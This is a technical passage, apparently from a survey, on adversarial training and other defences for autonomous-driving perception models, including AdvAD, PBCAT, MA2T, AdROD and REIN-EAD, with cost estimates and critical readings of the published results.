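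| Distance from the normal path | 24.0% |
| Absolute difference from the normal steering angles | 95.2% |

Total steering may not reveal a successful attack because the car can recover. If a pattern makes the car swerve 10 degrees left and the model then corrects by 10 degrees right, the total is zero, while the absolute difference is 20 degrees. The ranking of the measures also varies with the road. In left-hand bends, attacks based on total steering led to a lane violation in 82% of drives, compared with 35% for attacks based on distance from the path.

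A gradient for the motion also has to account for how each steering command changes the next image. None of the renderers above provides this, since they treat the camera's positions as given. The recorded drives of Yang and colleagues approximate it adequately while the car stays close to its normal path, but less well once it has left the lane.

### Patterns that transfer between models

A pattern transfers if it also fools models it wasn't optimised against. Transfer matters for training data for two reasons. First, rendering is slow, so a developer will want to compute patterns in advance and reuse them, but the model's weights change during training and a stored pattern has to work against the updated model. Second, real attackers may have only a similar model, and their patterns exploit weaknesses that many models share.

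A texture optimised against one detector usually transfers only partly to others. The *RAUCA* texture, which Zhou and colleagues optimised against YOLOv3, lowered that detector's precision from 70% to 30%. It lowered the precision of YOLOX, another detector, from 90% to 61%, but a random texture alone lowered it to 81%.

One remedy is to optimise a pattern against several models at once. Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving*, do this with a method called AdvAD. It minimises a weighted sum of losses, where each loss $L_m$ is high if detector $m$ still finds the object:

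$$\min_{T}\;\sum_{m}\alpha_m L_m(T)$$

Zhu and colleagues optimised patches on YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, which work in quite different ways, and also tested them on a third detector, SSD. On a standard collection of everyday photographs, SSD's mean average precision was 52.1% with a plain white patch, 37.5% with an older attack optimised on YOLOv5 alone and 32.1% with AdvAD. When they optimised the patch on YOLOv5 and SSD instead, SSD's precision fell to 21.0%, 11 points lower than when AdvAD was optimised without SSD.

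AdvAD also adjusts the weights $\alpha_m$ during the attack, but this hardly helps. With fixed weights, SSD's precision was 32.2% instead of 32.1%, and the differences for the other two detectors were below half a point. The rule lowers each weight in proportion to that model's loss. If two detectors start with weights of 0.5 and have losses of 0.6 and 0.2, a step of size 0.1 changes the weights to 0.44 and 0.48, or 0.48 and 0.52 after rescaling. The attack therefore gives slightly less weight to the detector that is harder to fool. For training data, a developer would probably want to give that detector more weight, so that the patterns also work on it.

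Apart from tests with printed patches, the evidence comes mostly from ordinary photographs. Zhu and colleagues placed patches on trucks in CARLA, but they show only example images and give no success rates for these scenes. Before training on transferable patterns, a developer should render them in the engine and measure their effect on a detector that was not used to optimise them. These patterns cannot replace new attacks on the current weights, because a pattern optimised to fool several models is rarely the worst case for any one of them.

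## Training the perception model on the attacks

Once attacks are cheap enough to compute in large numbers, the developer can train the model in a loop that alternates between attacking it and correcting it. The loop looks for weights $\theta$ that keep the loss low both in ordinary scenes and in attacked ones:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{e\sim P}\Big[(1-q)\,L\big(\theta,R(0,e),y_e\big)+q\max_{a\in\mathcal{A}}L\big(\theta,R(a,e),y_e\big)\Big]$$

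As before, $e$ is one draw of conditions from the distribution $P$, $y_e$ is the correct label, and $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of patterns and positions that the threat model allows. $R(a,e)$ is the image that the simulator renders when the attacker chooses $a$, and $R(0,e)$ is the same scene without a pattern. $q$ is the share of attacked images.

### The training loop

1. Draw conditions $e$ from $P$, set up the scene and save the correct labels $y_e$.
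2. With probability $1-q$, render the scene without a pattern and go to step 5.
3. Otherwise, take a starting pattern and improve it for $k$ gradient steps against the model's current weights, keeping it inside $\mathcal{A}$.
4. Render the finished pattern in the engine. Discard the image if the attacked object is hidden or covers too few pixels to recognise.
5. When a batch is full, update the weights once to lower the loss on all its images.
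6. If the loop reuses stored patterns, try them on the current model every few hundred updates and recompute those that no longer work.
7. After each pass through the data, measure clean performance and the success rate of new attacks on scenes outside the training set.

The formula has the maximum inside the average, so it describes an attacker who can change the pattern for every scene. To train against a printed sticker, the developer can compute one pattern over many scenes and reuse it in many training images, which also saves time.

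A developer could also compute all the attacks once against the original model and add the resulting images to the training set. This takes little compute, but the model only has to learn those patterns, while a real attacker can compute new ones against the trained weights. Refreshing a store of patterns during training is a compromise between this method and attacking the current model for every image.

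The attack's loss function matters too. YOLO detectors give each box an "objectness" score for whether it contains any object. *Adversarial Attack and Defense of YOLO Detectors* (2022) found that attacks on this score can harm detection in driving scenes more than attacks on the box's class or position, and that training on objectness attacks can make the detector more robust.

### What the rendering costs

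Suppose the training set has 100,000 images, each attack takes 10 steps and the simulator renders 20 images a second. One epoch, or pass through the data, then requires a million renders, which take about 14 hours on one simulator. If each step averaged over 40 views, as Athalye and colleagues did, an epoch would take 23 days.

| How the developer computes the attacks | Renders per epoch | Time on one simulator |
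|---|---|---|
| 10 steps in the engine for every image | 1,000,000 | 13.9 hours |
| 10 steps by compositing, then one render | 100,000 | 1.4 hours |
| One attack step per weight update, with the pattern carried over | 100,000 | 1.4 hours |
| 1,000 stored patterns, refreshed once with 100 engine steps each | 200,000 | 2.8 hours |

These times cover rendering only. CARLA-GeAR was far slower, probably because it cleared and refilled the scene for every image, so it makes sense to render several images, with different camera positions and patterns, before clearing a scene. Running eight simulators in parallel would cut the 14 hours to under two.

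### PBCAT

Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *PBCAT*, describe a training method for object detectors that keeps the attack almost free. It combines small, strong patches with faint noise over the whole image. The software prepares each training image as follows:

1. It gives each labelled object a 50% chance of receiving a patch.
2. It picks a random position for the patch, usually near the middle of the object's bounding box. The patch is a square whose side is 0.28 times the box's diagonal. For a pedestrian 50 pixels wide and 100 high, this is 32 pixels.
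3. It divides the patch into 8 × 8 sub-patches and computes the gradient of the loss for every pixel. It keeps the 32 sub-patches with the largest average gradient, because changes there affect the loss most.
4. It changes the colour values in these sub-patches by up to 64 levels out of 255.
5. It adds noise of up to 4 levels to the whole image.

The total change to the image $x$ is

$$\delta=\mathrm{Apply}(\delta_p\odot M,\,x)+\delta_g$$

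where $\delta_p$ is the patch, the mask $M$ is 1 in the chosen sub-patches and 0 elsewhere, and $\delta_g$ is the faint noise.

The random position prevents the detector from relying on the patch to locate the pedestrian. If every patch sat in the exact middle of the pedestrian's box and had a fixed size relative to it, the detector could learn to find the patch and draw the box around it, doing well in training but learning little about pedestrians.

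The method adds little computation because the backward pass that computes the gradients for the weights can also compute them for the pixels. The software uses both to update the weights and move the pattern by one step at the same time. It repeats this eight times on each batch and goes through the data one-eighth as often, so 48 epochs' worth of updates take six passes. Each step changes a colour value in the patch by 8 levels, so eight steps in the same direction take it from zero to the limit of 64.

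Older methods for training on patches were designed for classifiers, which handle one object per image. According to the appendix of *PBCAT* (2025), one of these methods tests several patch positions at every step and repeats this for each object. With five objects, ten steps and four positions, it needs 250 passes through the network per update, compared with one for PBCAT. On eight GPUs, PBCAT took 44 hours to train the detector Faster R-CNN, while training on faint noise alone took 34. For two other detectors, training time increased by closer to 50%, mainly because the software chose the patch positions on the CPU.

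The main test was detecting people. The figures are average precision in per cent. The attacker computed a new attack against each trained model.

| Training | No attack | Patch | Patterned clothing | Camouflage clothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 96.2 | 37.3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Faint noise only | 95.9 | 56.1 | 30.5 | 39.6 |
| PBCAT | 95.4 | 77.6 | 60.2 | 56.4 |

Li and colleagues also tested ten defences that filter the image or the network's internal signals, or add a protective frame around the image. The best scores among them were 64.4% against the patch and about 6% against either kind of clothing. PBCAT's results on clothing are notable because the training images contained no clothing attacks.

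A detector trained only on square patches scored 35.4% against the patch attack, slightly less than with ordinary training. Adding the faint noise raised this to 72.8%. Choosing sub-patches by gradient mainly helped against clothing attacks, raising the score from 24.9% to 63.3% for patterned clothing and from 19.5% to 56.4% for camouflage clothing. In the main results, what appears to be the same model scores 60.2% against patterned clothing, and the paper does not explain the difference.

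A developer might expect larger patches to protect better against clothing or a fully painted car, but they did not. These models used 16 sub-patches instead of 64:

| Side of the patch, relative to the box's diagonal | Patch | Patterned clothing | Camouflage clothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.28 | 78.3 | 50.8 | 46.2 |
| 0.42 | 80.4 | 49.1 | 38.5 |
| 0.57 | 63.4 | 24.6 | 43.6 |

At the largest size, the patch on the 50-pixel-wide pedestrian would be 63 pixels wide, so even half of its sub-patches can hide most of the person. Li and colleagues call the result a training collapse, which is a strong term because the model still does far better against clothing attacks than an undefended one. They guess that such large patches destroy too much information about the object and that the model may lack the capacity to handle them. A label is only useful if the image still contains some evidence for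 it, so the attacks in the set $\mathcal{A}$ used in training should leave enough of the object visible.

The method is also sensitive to its settings. Keeping 70% of the sub-patches instead of 50% lowered the score against patterned clothing from 60.2% to 19.0%. A team that applies the method to driving data will probably have to retune it. The method needs a backbone (the part of the network that extracts features) already adversarially trained on a large image collection. Li and colleagues left out YOLO detectors because nobody had published such a backbone for them.

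### Moving PBCAT into a simulator

PBCAT trained on COCO, a collection of about 118,000 everyday photographs with 80 kinds of object. It pastes the patches onto the photographs without accounting for shade or for objects in front of the patches. A patch may also land on the background, because a pedestrian's bounding box includes the space beside the head and between the legs.

In CARLA, the developer could use the exact pixel labels to keep the patch on the object. The sub-patches would become squares of a texture, and the developer would sum the gradient for each square over all the pixels it covers in several images of the same approach. The software would then choose the squares that matter at the distance where the car has to decide, as well as those that matter close up. The developer would still add the faint noise digitally after rendering, since it only serves to improve the training.

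Recycled gradients suit a simulator because each weight update needs only one new render per image. A run as long as the one on COCO would take 5.7 million renders, or 79 hours on one simulator. Two simulators would roughly keep pace with the network training, which takes 44 hours.

CARLA's towns look artificial and contain fewer kinds of object than COCO, so a detector trained only on images of them may get worse on real images even if its clean performance in CARLA stays high. Keeping photographs in the clean training data is a simple precaution, and some of the attacked images could be photographs too.

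### Training depth networks without depth labels

Many depth networks train without labels, on pairs of neighbouring views from two cameras or from one moving camera. The network estimates the depth of each pixel in the first view. The software uses this depth to calculate where the point shown in that pixel appears in the second view, copies the colour from there to rebuild the first view, and compares the result with the real one.

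With cameras 0.54 m apart and a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a car 9 m away shifts by 60 pixels between the views. If a pattern makes the network place the car at 15 m, the software calculates a shift of only 36 pixels and copies colours from a point 24 pixels from the correct one. The rebuilt car looks distorted, and this distortion is the training signal.

Cheng, Han and colleagues use this for adversarial training in *Self-supervised Adversarial Training of Monocular Depth Estimation against Physical-World Attacks*, which extends their earlier *Adversarial Training of Self-supervised Monocular Depth Estimation against Physical-World Attacks* (2023). Their loop works as follows:

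1. Paste a photograph of a car into both views of a real street, at a random distance of 5 to 10 m and an angle of up to 30 degrees, with the correct perspective for each camera.
2. Compute a pattern that makes the car look further away. It may change at most a tenth of the car's pixels, but by any amount. Add it to a copy of the first view.
3. Estimate the depth from the attacked copy.
4. Use this depth to rebuild the first view from the clean second view.
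5. Compare the result with the clean first view, and update the weights to reduce the difference:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathrm{diff}\big(I_t,\;\hat I_t\big),\qquad \hat I_t[u,v]=I_s\big[\pi\big(u,v,D_\theta(I_t')\big)\big]$$

$I_t$ and $I_s$ are the two clean views, $I_t'$ is the attacked copy, $D_\theta$ is the network's depth estimate, and $\pi$ maps a pixel of the first view to its position in the second.

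A new attack of the same kind changed the Monodepth2 network's estimate of the car's depth by 6.08 m before training and by 0.25 m afterwards. When the pattern could cover a third of the car, the changes were 9.99 m and 0.52 m. The average error on clean images rose only from 2.13 m to 2.16 m. Fine-tuning an existing network took about ten hours on one graphics card. Training from scratch took 70 hours and made the network more robust, but raised the clean error to 2.47 m.

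Cheng and colleagues also varied the training distances and found that 5 to 10 m worked best, even though the tests went up to 30 m. Patterns on distant cars cover few pixels and have little effect on the model, so it learns less from them. Training only at 5 m was worse because the patterns did not vary in size.

The main weakness is that the attacked object in training was always the same black SUV. On other objects, the remaining error was larger: 0.65 m for a blue saloon, 1.41 m for a white one, 1.57 m for a grey SUV and 1.62 m for a traffic barrier. A simulator would help because the developer can attack dozens of vehicle models from all sides. It would also replace the flat photograph with a correctly shaped car, and the second view would need only one more render.

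Exact depth labels, another advantage of a simulator, may matter less than expected. When Cheng and colleagues trained on attacked images with true depth as the label, the error under attack was still 0.75 m. They think rebuilding the view works better because the network was designed for that procedure.

### Adding the scenes that fail

A model can also fail in scenes without an adversarial pattern, for example because a white car is hard to see against a bright sky. Counterexample-guided augmentation searches for such scenes and adds them to the training set. Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues (2018), in *Counterexample-Guided Data Augmentation*, applied it to object detection for driving and found that it compared favourably with ordinary augmentation, which transforms existing images, for instance by cropping or flipping them.

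Their software generates scenes, runs the detector and records each failure in an "error table". If the table lists the position, colour and brightness of the cars in the failed scenes, the developer can see what these scenes have in common and generate more of them. *VERIFAI* (2019), a toolkit that includes the method, offers three ways of choosing the new training images:

- Pick failures from the table at random.
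- Pick the failures that are most similar to each other.
- Use principal component analysis, which finds the combinations of properties that vary most among the failures, and generate new scenes along them.

Choosing failures at random gives the most variety, while choosing similar ones concentrates the training on one weakness. Either way, the developer has to repeat the search for failures after training, because the retrained model may fail elsewhere.

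This method searches over the conditions $e$, while adversarial training searches over the attacker's choice $a$. A developer can combine the two by defining the conditions in a Scenic program, searching for those in which the detector's predictions are already uncertain, and then computing patterns for these scenes. But a training set full of rare failures no longer matches the distribution $P$, so the developer should measure clean performance on scenes drawn from $P$.

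### Training an end-to-end driving model

An attack on an end-to-end model can target different outputs. Zhang and colleagues' method, MA2T, adds noise to the inputs of the five modules in the end-to-end model UniAD, choosing the noise to maximise the sum of all the modules' losses. This worked better than choosing the noise at each point to maximise only the nearest module's loss, or only the planning loss.

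MA2T also changes how much each module's loss counts in training. Every 100 batches, the software checks how fast each loss is falling and gives more weight to the modules that are improving slowly:

$$R_j=\frac{L_j^{t-1}}{L_j^{t-2}},\qquad \gamma_j=\exp\!\left(\frac{R_j-\bar R}{\sigma_R}\right),\qquad W_j\leftarrow 0.2\,W_j+0.8\,\frac{N\gamma_j}{\sum_k\gamma_k}$$

$L_j$ is the loss of module $j$, $W_j$ is its weight, $N$ is the number of modules, and $\bar R$ and $\sigma_R$ are the mean and standard deviation of the ratios $R_j$.

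The weights reported for UniAD stay within about 2% of 1, which is hard to reconcile with this formula. Dividing by the standard deviation always spreads out the modules' values, even when their losses fall at almost the same rate. With five evenly spaced ratios, the new terms would range from about 0.15 to 2.6. The code probably differs from the description, so anyone reproducing the method should check this first.

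One epoch of training UniAD took a day on eight high-end graphics cards, so Zhang and colleagues stopped after three epochs. They tested UniAD and a second model, VAD, on nuScenes, a dataset of recorded drives. The test was open-loop, and the figures are the average distance in metres between the planned and recorded paths over three seconds.

| Attack | UniAD, ordinary | UniAD, MA2T | VAD, ordinary | VAD, MA2T |
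|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.08 | 1.28 | 0.73 | 1.08 |
| One gradient step | 2.18 | 1.62 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| PGD, limit per value | 2.43 | 1.72 | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| AutoAttack, a combination of attacks | 2.55 | 1.78 | 1.35 | 1.24 |
| Noise computed on the other model | 2.12 | 1.61 | 0.76 | 0.72 |

For UniAD, the results look plausible. MA2T reduces the error under PGD from 2.43 m to 1.72 m, compared with 2.00 m for ordinary adversarial training on PGD. Four simpler kinds of adversarial training did better than MA2T against the one-step attack, with errors of 1.30 to 1.47 m. The paper is also inconsistent about the size of the effect. In an experiment on the module weights, which seems to use the same PGD attack, the error with MA2T is 1.23 m instead of 1.72 m.

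The VAD results are stranger, because the defended model has a larger error on clean images (1.08 m) than under PGD (0.89 m) or with noise from UniAD (0.72 m). The strongest attack on the planned path cannot produce a smaller error than no attack, since an attacker can always leave the image unchanged. But PGD here maximises the total loss, so the planning error could fall by accident while other losses rise. Training on noisy inputs may also have made the model plan worse without noise. UniAD went through similar training and shows no such effect, however, so the clean figure may also be wrong.

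Until someone resolves this, it is safer to assume that the defended VAD's worst-case error is at least 1.08 m. On these figures, the defence was a poor choice for VAD, because it added 0.35 m to the clean error, while PGD had added only 0.20 m to the undefended model's error. The defence reduced the error under AutoAttack by 0.11 m, so by the break-even formula from the discussion of threat models, it is worthwhile only if attackers reach at least 76% of all images. For UniAD, the threshold is 21%.

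Zhang and colleagues also tested both models in closed-loop drives in CARLA. They measured performance with the driving score, which combines the share of the route completed with penalties for collisions and other violations.

| Model | Ordinary, no attack | Ordinary, attacked | MA2T, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| UniAD | 39.42 | 37.91 | 38.86 |
| VAD | 37.72 | 25.64 | 35.39 |

The text of the paper gives the defended VAD a score of 26.87 instead of 35.39. This changes the conclusion, because MA2T recovers 81% of the lost score if 35.39 is correct and 10% if 26.87 is. The success rates for single tasks support the higher figure. For example, the defended VAD completed 16.7% of overtaking manoeuvres, while the ordinary model completed 17.5% without an attack and none under attack. The UniAD results may contain another error, since the success rates for emergency braking and traffic signs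 are both 27.41%.

Even the higher score is weak evidence about roadside attacks, because the attack was one fixed noise pattern that the software added to every camera image. An attacker would need access to the camera's data to do this. The table also has no score for the defended models without an attack, which a developer would need to judge how much the defence lowers normal performance. UniAD lost only 1.5 points to the attack without the defence, so the defence had few lost points to recover.

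### Does the training carry over to other attacks?

A model can become robust to the attacks in its training data but stay vulnerable to others. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this on two models in *Revisiting Adversarial Perception Attacks and Defense Methods on Autonomous Driving Systems*. The driving model of OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance system, estimates the distance to the car ahead, and the other model, a YOLOv8 detector, detects stop signs.

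They computed attack images in advance, retrained each model on one kind and tested it on the others. They also trained on a mix. For the distance model, these are the average errors in metres when the car ahead was within 20 m:

| Training images | One-step attack (FGSM) | Auto-PGD | CAP-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 18.3 | 34.5 | 29.6 |
| Random noise | 4.2 | 7.4 | 5.9 |
| FGSM | – | 16.8 | 12.5 |
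| Auto-PGD | 2.9 | – | 6.5 |
| Mix, including random noise | 4.2 | 5.8 | 4.9 |

Auto-PGD is a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, and CAP-Attack computes a patch on the car ahead while driving. Chen and colleagues conclude that mixed training gives the most balanced protection, but training on random noise that wasn't optimised against the model worked nearly as well. This is probably because the test images came from attacks on the original model, and any retraining changes the weights those attacks relied on, which may make them less effective. A fair test would generate new attacks against each retrained model. Testing a model retrained on clean images would also show how much of the gain comes from retraining alone.

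The stop-sign detector gives the clearest example of overfitting. After training on images with RP2, a sticker attack, it found 60.4% of the signs under FGSM, compared with 61.0% for the original detector. Under random noise it found 54.5%, compared with 63.1% for the original. The detector that trained on the mix found 95.2% under FGSM and 96.7% under random noise.

These figures are recall because the paper's average precision for the retrained detectors looks wrong. Under Auto-PGD, the mixed detector has 97.6% recall and 99.1% precision, so by the usual calculation its average precision must be at least 96.7%, but the paper lists 87.9%.

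Chen and colleagues warn that mixed training worsens distance estimates at long range, where the average error reached −43 m. That figure is a single result, for random noise at 60 to 80 m. The same model's average error at that distance was below 1.5 m under each of the three stronger attacks, so the figure may be an isolated failure or a misprint. The averages also use signed errors, so an estimate 10 m too long cancels one 10 m too short.

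Adversarial training has the clear advantage of adding no computation while the car drives. By contrast, simple image filters took about 20 ms per image. Repairing an image with a diffusion model, a network that generates images by removing noise, took one to two seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 14 to 28 m.

Wu, Guo and colleagues (2026) show in *AdROD* that training on attacks against one kind of object may give little protection against attacks on others. They compared their defence, AdROD, with a detector trained on attacked stop signs. The figures are attack success rates in per cent for patches added digitally to photographs.

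| Attacked object | No defence | Trained on stop signs | AdROD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign (SysAdv patch) | 73 | 19 | 20 |
| Traffic light (wide patch) | 73 | 48 | 20 |
| Car (freely placed patch) | 87 | 50 | 29 |
| Person (square patch) | 59 | 65 | 9 |

The training protected stop signs very well, traffic lights and cars somewhat, and people not at all. The protection from PBCAT, which put patches on 80 kinds of object, did carry over to new attacks on people, so the failure to protect people probably comes more from narrow training data than from adversarial training itself. A developer can check for this failure by leaving one attack family and one class of object out of the training and testing on them afterward.

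AdROD avoids the problem by not training on attacks. A small network turns random numbers into weight changes for up to ten versions of the detector. Each version also shuffles the pixels within 4 × 4 blocks of the image in its own way and is trained on images shuffled that way. A patch that fools one version is less likely to fool the rest, and strong disagreement between them suggests an attack. Average precision on clean images fell from 56.2% to 54.1%, close to the 53.9% of the detector trained on stop signs.

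Running all ten versions takes 13 times as long as running the plain detector, and a small onboard computer processes 5.4 images a second this way. A second mode runs only the plain detector until an object it has been tracking suddenly disappears for three images. This mode processed 68.7 images a second without an attack and an average of 13.9 under attack.

Wu and colleagues also tested attackers who knew everything about AdROD except the random numbers used during the drive. The success rate on stop signs rose only from 19.5% to 25.7%. However, an attacker who optimised the patch against ten generated detectors did worse than one who used two or one who attacked only the plain detector. A better-informed attacker could have used the simpler patch, so the search must have stopped too early. The risk from an adaptive attacker is probably higher than these tests measured.

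A printed patch on a real stop sign made the plain detector miss the sign in 78% of images at 12 to 8 m and in all images at 8 to 4 m, but had no effect beyond 12 m. Both modes of AdROD cut the attack's average success rate to below 6%, and the detector that had trained on stop signs did about as well. In a separate test with another team's vehicle at 20 km/h, AdROD was less effective, lowering the attack's success rate from about 75% to between 22% and 35%.

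Wu and colleagues also ran closed-loop drives in CARLA, in which the car had to detect the attacked sign in three images before braking. The undefended car missed more stops as its speed increased. With AdROD, the car missed no stops at speeds up to 35 km/h, and at 40 km/h it occasionally missed one, but only in the on-demand mode. The drives did not include the detector trained on stop signs, which would have been the most useful comparison because it protects the sign about as well as AdROD in single images and needs no extra computing time.

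## Training the model to move and look again

The defences described so far work on whatever images the camera records. Another approach lets the model choose its next viewpoint. A patch that hides a car from one angle may fail from another, so a model that moves the camera and combines several views might correct its first mistake. Training such a model requires an interactive simulator, because the views it will choose aren't known in advance.

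*Embodied Active Defense* introduced this idea as EAD. The same group then revised it as REIN-EAD and tested the new version on faces, scanned objects and vehicles in CARLA (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2025, *Reinforced Embodied Active Defense*).

### How EAD works

EAD consists of two networks. The perception model $f$ receives the current image $o_t$ and a belief $b_{t-1}$, which is a set of numbers summarising the earlier images. It returns a prediction $\hat y_t$ and an updated belief. The policy $\pi$ turns this belief into an action $a_t$, which rotates the camera around the object:

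$$\{\hat y_t,b_t\}=f(o_t,b_{t-1};\theta),\qquad a_t\sim\pi(b_t;\phi)$$

This is a partially observed Markov decision process. The next image depends on the scene and the camera's state $s_t$, but the model sees only images of the scene. The state is two angles, yaw (around the object) and pitch (above it). An action adds to these angles, so $s_{t+1}=s_t+a_t$, and the simulator renders the next image from the new angles.

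Training adjusts both networks to lower the same loss:

$$\min_{\theta,\phi}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\sum_{p\in\mathcal{P}_x}L(\hat y_t,y)\Big]$$

Here $x$ is a scene, $y$ is its correct label, and $\mathcal{P}_x$ is the set of patches that fool the model in that scene. The simulator draws each patch $p$ into every image with the right perspective for the camera's current angle.

The perception model gets its gradient in the usual way. For the policy, the developer has to know how the loss would change if the camera turned slightly further:

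$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \phi}=\frac{\partial L}{\partial o_{t+1}}\cdot\frac{\partial o_{t+1}}{\partial s_{t+1}}\cdot\frac{\partial a_t}{\partial \phi}$$

The middle factor measures how each pixel changes with the camera angle. CARLA does not supply this gradient, so EAD trained in EG3D, a neural network that does supply it and generates images of faces or cars from any chosen angle. Following the gradients through four steps takes nearly 90 GB of graphics memory, so EAD updates both networks after every second step to reduce memory use.

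During training, EAD fills the patches with random noise instead of computing attacks, on the argument that enough random patches will eventually include every adversarial one. This is true only in the limit, because a patch of 30 × 30 pixels has 2,700 colour values and no feasible number of random draws will hit on an optimised pattern. The noise probably teaches the model to recognise an object despite a distracting area. In a face-recognition test, adding the noise patches reduced the success rate of an adaptive attack from 15.6% to 8.3%.

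### What REIN-EAD changed

In theory, EAD's policy picks whichever view most reduces the uncertainty about the label at the next step. Written with the entropy $H$, a measure of uncertainty, it maximises

$$H(y\mid b_{t-1})-H(y\mid b_{t-1},o_t)$$

This strategy is greedy. Suppose a patch covers a car's door, and the clearest view of the car is 50 degrees away, past angles where the patch works especially well. A greedy policy may never cross those angles. Yang and colleagues found that EAD often returned to views it had already seen, including ones where the patch was effective.

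REIN-EAD judges the policy by the prediction after the last step, $K$:

$$\min_{\theta,\phi}\;\mathbb{E}\sum_{p\in\mathcal{P}_x}\Big[L(\hat y_K,y)+\lambda H(\hat y_K\mid b_{K-1},o_K)\Big]$$

The second term penalises an uncertain final prediction. Yang and colleagues prove that the best multi-step policy gains at least as much information as the greedy one. This is nearly true by definition, since the greedy policy is one of the candidates, and the proof does not guarantee that training will find the best policy.

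A single score at the end of an episode tells the policy little about which movement helped. REIN-EAD therefore gives a reward after every step:

$$r_t=L(\hat y_{t-1},y)-\gamma L(\hat y_t,y),\qquad \sum_{t=1}^{K}\gamma^{t-1}r_t=L(\hat y_0,y)-\gamma^{K}L(\hat y_K,y)$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.95. In the sum, all the intermediate losses cancel, so a policy can afford a temporarily worse view if it leads to a better one. Yang and colleagues call the reward "uncertainty-oriented", but it uses the loss on the correct label, which the simulator knows. A reward based only on the model's own uncertainty can encourage confident mistakes. With that reward, the strongest face attack succeeded in 11.4% of cases, compared with 7.4% in the main results for REIN-EAD. (The table that compares the rewards lists 4.2% for REIN-EAD, but this appears to be the figure for a different attack.)

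Because the reward needs only finished images, the simulator no longer has to be differentiable. The policy learns by trial and error with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning method. PPO estimates the advantage $\hat A_t$ of each action, meaning how much better it turned out than expected, and maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min\big(R\,\hat A_t,\;\mathrm{clip}(R,1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_t\big)\Big],\qquad R=\frac{\pi(a_t\mid b_t;\phi)}{\pi(a_t\mid b_t;\phi_{\text{old}})}$$

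If $\epsilon$ is 0.2 and a good action had a probability of 0.50, the objective stops rewarding increases beyond 0.60. This keeps one lucky episode from changing the policy too much. Meanwhile, the perception model keeps learning from the correct labels, and training did not converge without this. Both EAD and REIN-EAD first train the perception model alone on random camera movements, because a policy cannot learn much from unreliable predictions.

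REIN-EAD replaces the noise with offline adversarial patch approximation (OAPA). Before training, OAPA uses projected gradient descent to compute a set of patches against the part of the network that extracts image features. Computing them for around 50,000 training images took about 20 minutes on eight graphics cards. In the face and object experiments, the patches do not become outdated during training, because the feature extractor stays frozen. However, the defence relies on the layers that combine the views, and the patches never target those layers.

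Training REIN-EAD on faces took 188 GPU-hours, compared with 376 for a conventional adversarial training method, which computes new patches throughout. Yang and colleagues also describe REIN-EAD as faster to train than EAD, but their table lists 175 hours for EAD.

### One episode with a patched car

In the CARLA experiment, the camera can circle a vehicle by up to 60 degrees to either side, at a pitch of 5 to 35 degrees. The confidences below are invented to show the arithmetic. The loss is the negative logarithm of the confidence that a car is there.

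1. The simulator places a car with a patch on its side and renders it with the camera facing the patch. The perception model's confidence is 0.20, so the loss is 1.61, and a detector with a threshold of 0.5 would miss the car.
2. The policy turns the camera 25 degrees around the car. The patch looks narrower, and one end of the car comes into view. The perception model combines both images, and its confidence rises to 0.50. The loss is 0.69 and the reward is 1.61 − 0.95 × 0.69 = 0.95.
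3. The policy raises the camera by 10 degrees. This view is less clear, the confidence drops to 0.45, and the reward is −0.07.
4. The policy turns the camera another 30 degrees. The patch now has 57% of its original width. The confidence reaches 0.90, the loss falls to 0.11, and the reward is 0.70.
5. PPO updates the policy using these rewards. The discounted total is 1.52, which depends only on the first and last losses, so the poor view in step 3 costs little. The perception model also trains on all four images with the correct label.

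After training, there are no labels or rewards. The two networks run as before, and the last prediction counts.

### Results in CARLA

Yang and colleagues used all 41 of CARLA's vehicle models and a small YOLOv5 detector. The patch sat on the vehicle's side and covered 25% of its bounding box in the starting view. Each attack averaged over 100 views per step and was designed to make the detector miss the vehicle. The figures are average precision in per cent, averaged over overlap thresholds from 0.5 to 0.95.

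| Defence | No attack | EoT | SIB | UAP | AdvCaT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.0 | 28.5 | 28.6 | 35.9 | 38.9 |
| Gradient smoothing | 80.3 | 74.7 | 72.6 | 57.8 | 51.3 |
| Patch removal, trained on attacks | 80.9 | 76.1 | 75.5 | 75.2 | 40.5 |
| REIN-EAD | 83.2 | 82.8 | 82.0 | 82.1 | 82.9 |

EoT stands for expectation over transformation, and SIB also disturbs the features inside the network. UAP uses one patch for all vehicles, and AdvCaT produces a camouflage pattern in colours taken from the surroundings. The patch remover had learned to find noisy patterns and missed the camouflage. REIN-EAD lost at most 1.2 points under any attack, and it also did well against patch shapes it had not trained on.

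These results are impressive, but the comparison favours REIN-EAD because it combines several views, while the other defences process single images. The comparison doesn't include an ordinary detector given the same number of views. The test used new locations but the same 41 vehicle models as training. The attacks targeted the detector and its features, but none targeted the policy and perception model together.

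The earlier EAD paper includes a more road-like test, using the detector Mask R-CNN on 360 CARLA-GeAR scenes with patches on billboards. Mean average precision was 46.6% without an attack and between 30.6% and 34.2% under three attacks. EAD raised the attacked scores to about 39.4%, compared with 36.4 to 37.8% for the best other defence. EAD recovered between 40% and 55% of the loss, far less than REIN-EAD did in its own test. The detectors and attacks differ, and EAD had trained on generated cars instead of CARLA scenes, which could explain the gap. Another possible cause is that moving around a car uncovers parts the patch does not touch, while a billboard patch affects the detector from the background.

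REIN-EAD also classified 1,192 scanned objects from 176 classes, with patches covering 20% of the bounding box. An attack optimised over many 3D views succeeded against it in 4.3% of cases, compared with 96.2% for the undefended model and 7.3% for conventional adversarial training. An adaptive attack succeeded in 29.0% of cases against REIN-EAD and 59.8% against adversarial training. Moving the camera did not help when the patch hid the feature that identified the object. For example, a green doll with a patch over its face was classified as broccoli from every angle.

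### Random movement and adaptive attacks

The only test of whether the policy's choices matter used faces. The camera could move only about 20 degrees sideways and 14 degrees up or down, to stop the policy from turning until the patch disappeared. The attacker tried to make the model mistake one person for another. The figures are attack success rates in per cent.

| Model | Patch optimised for one view | Patch optimised for ±15 degrees |
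|---|---|---|
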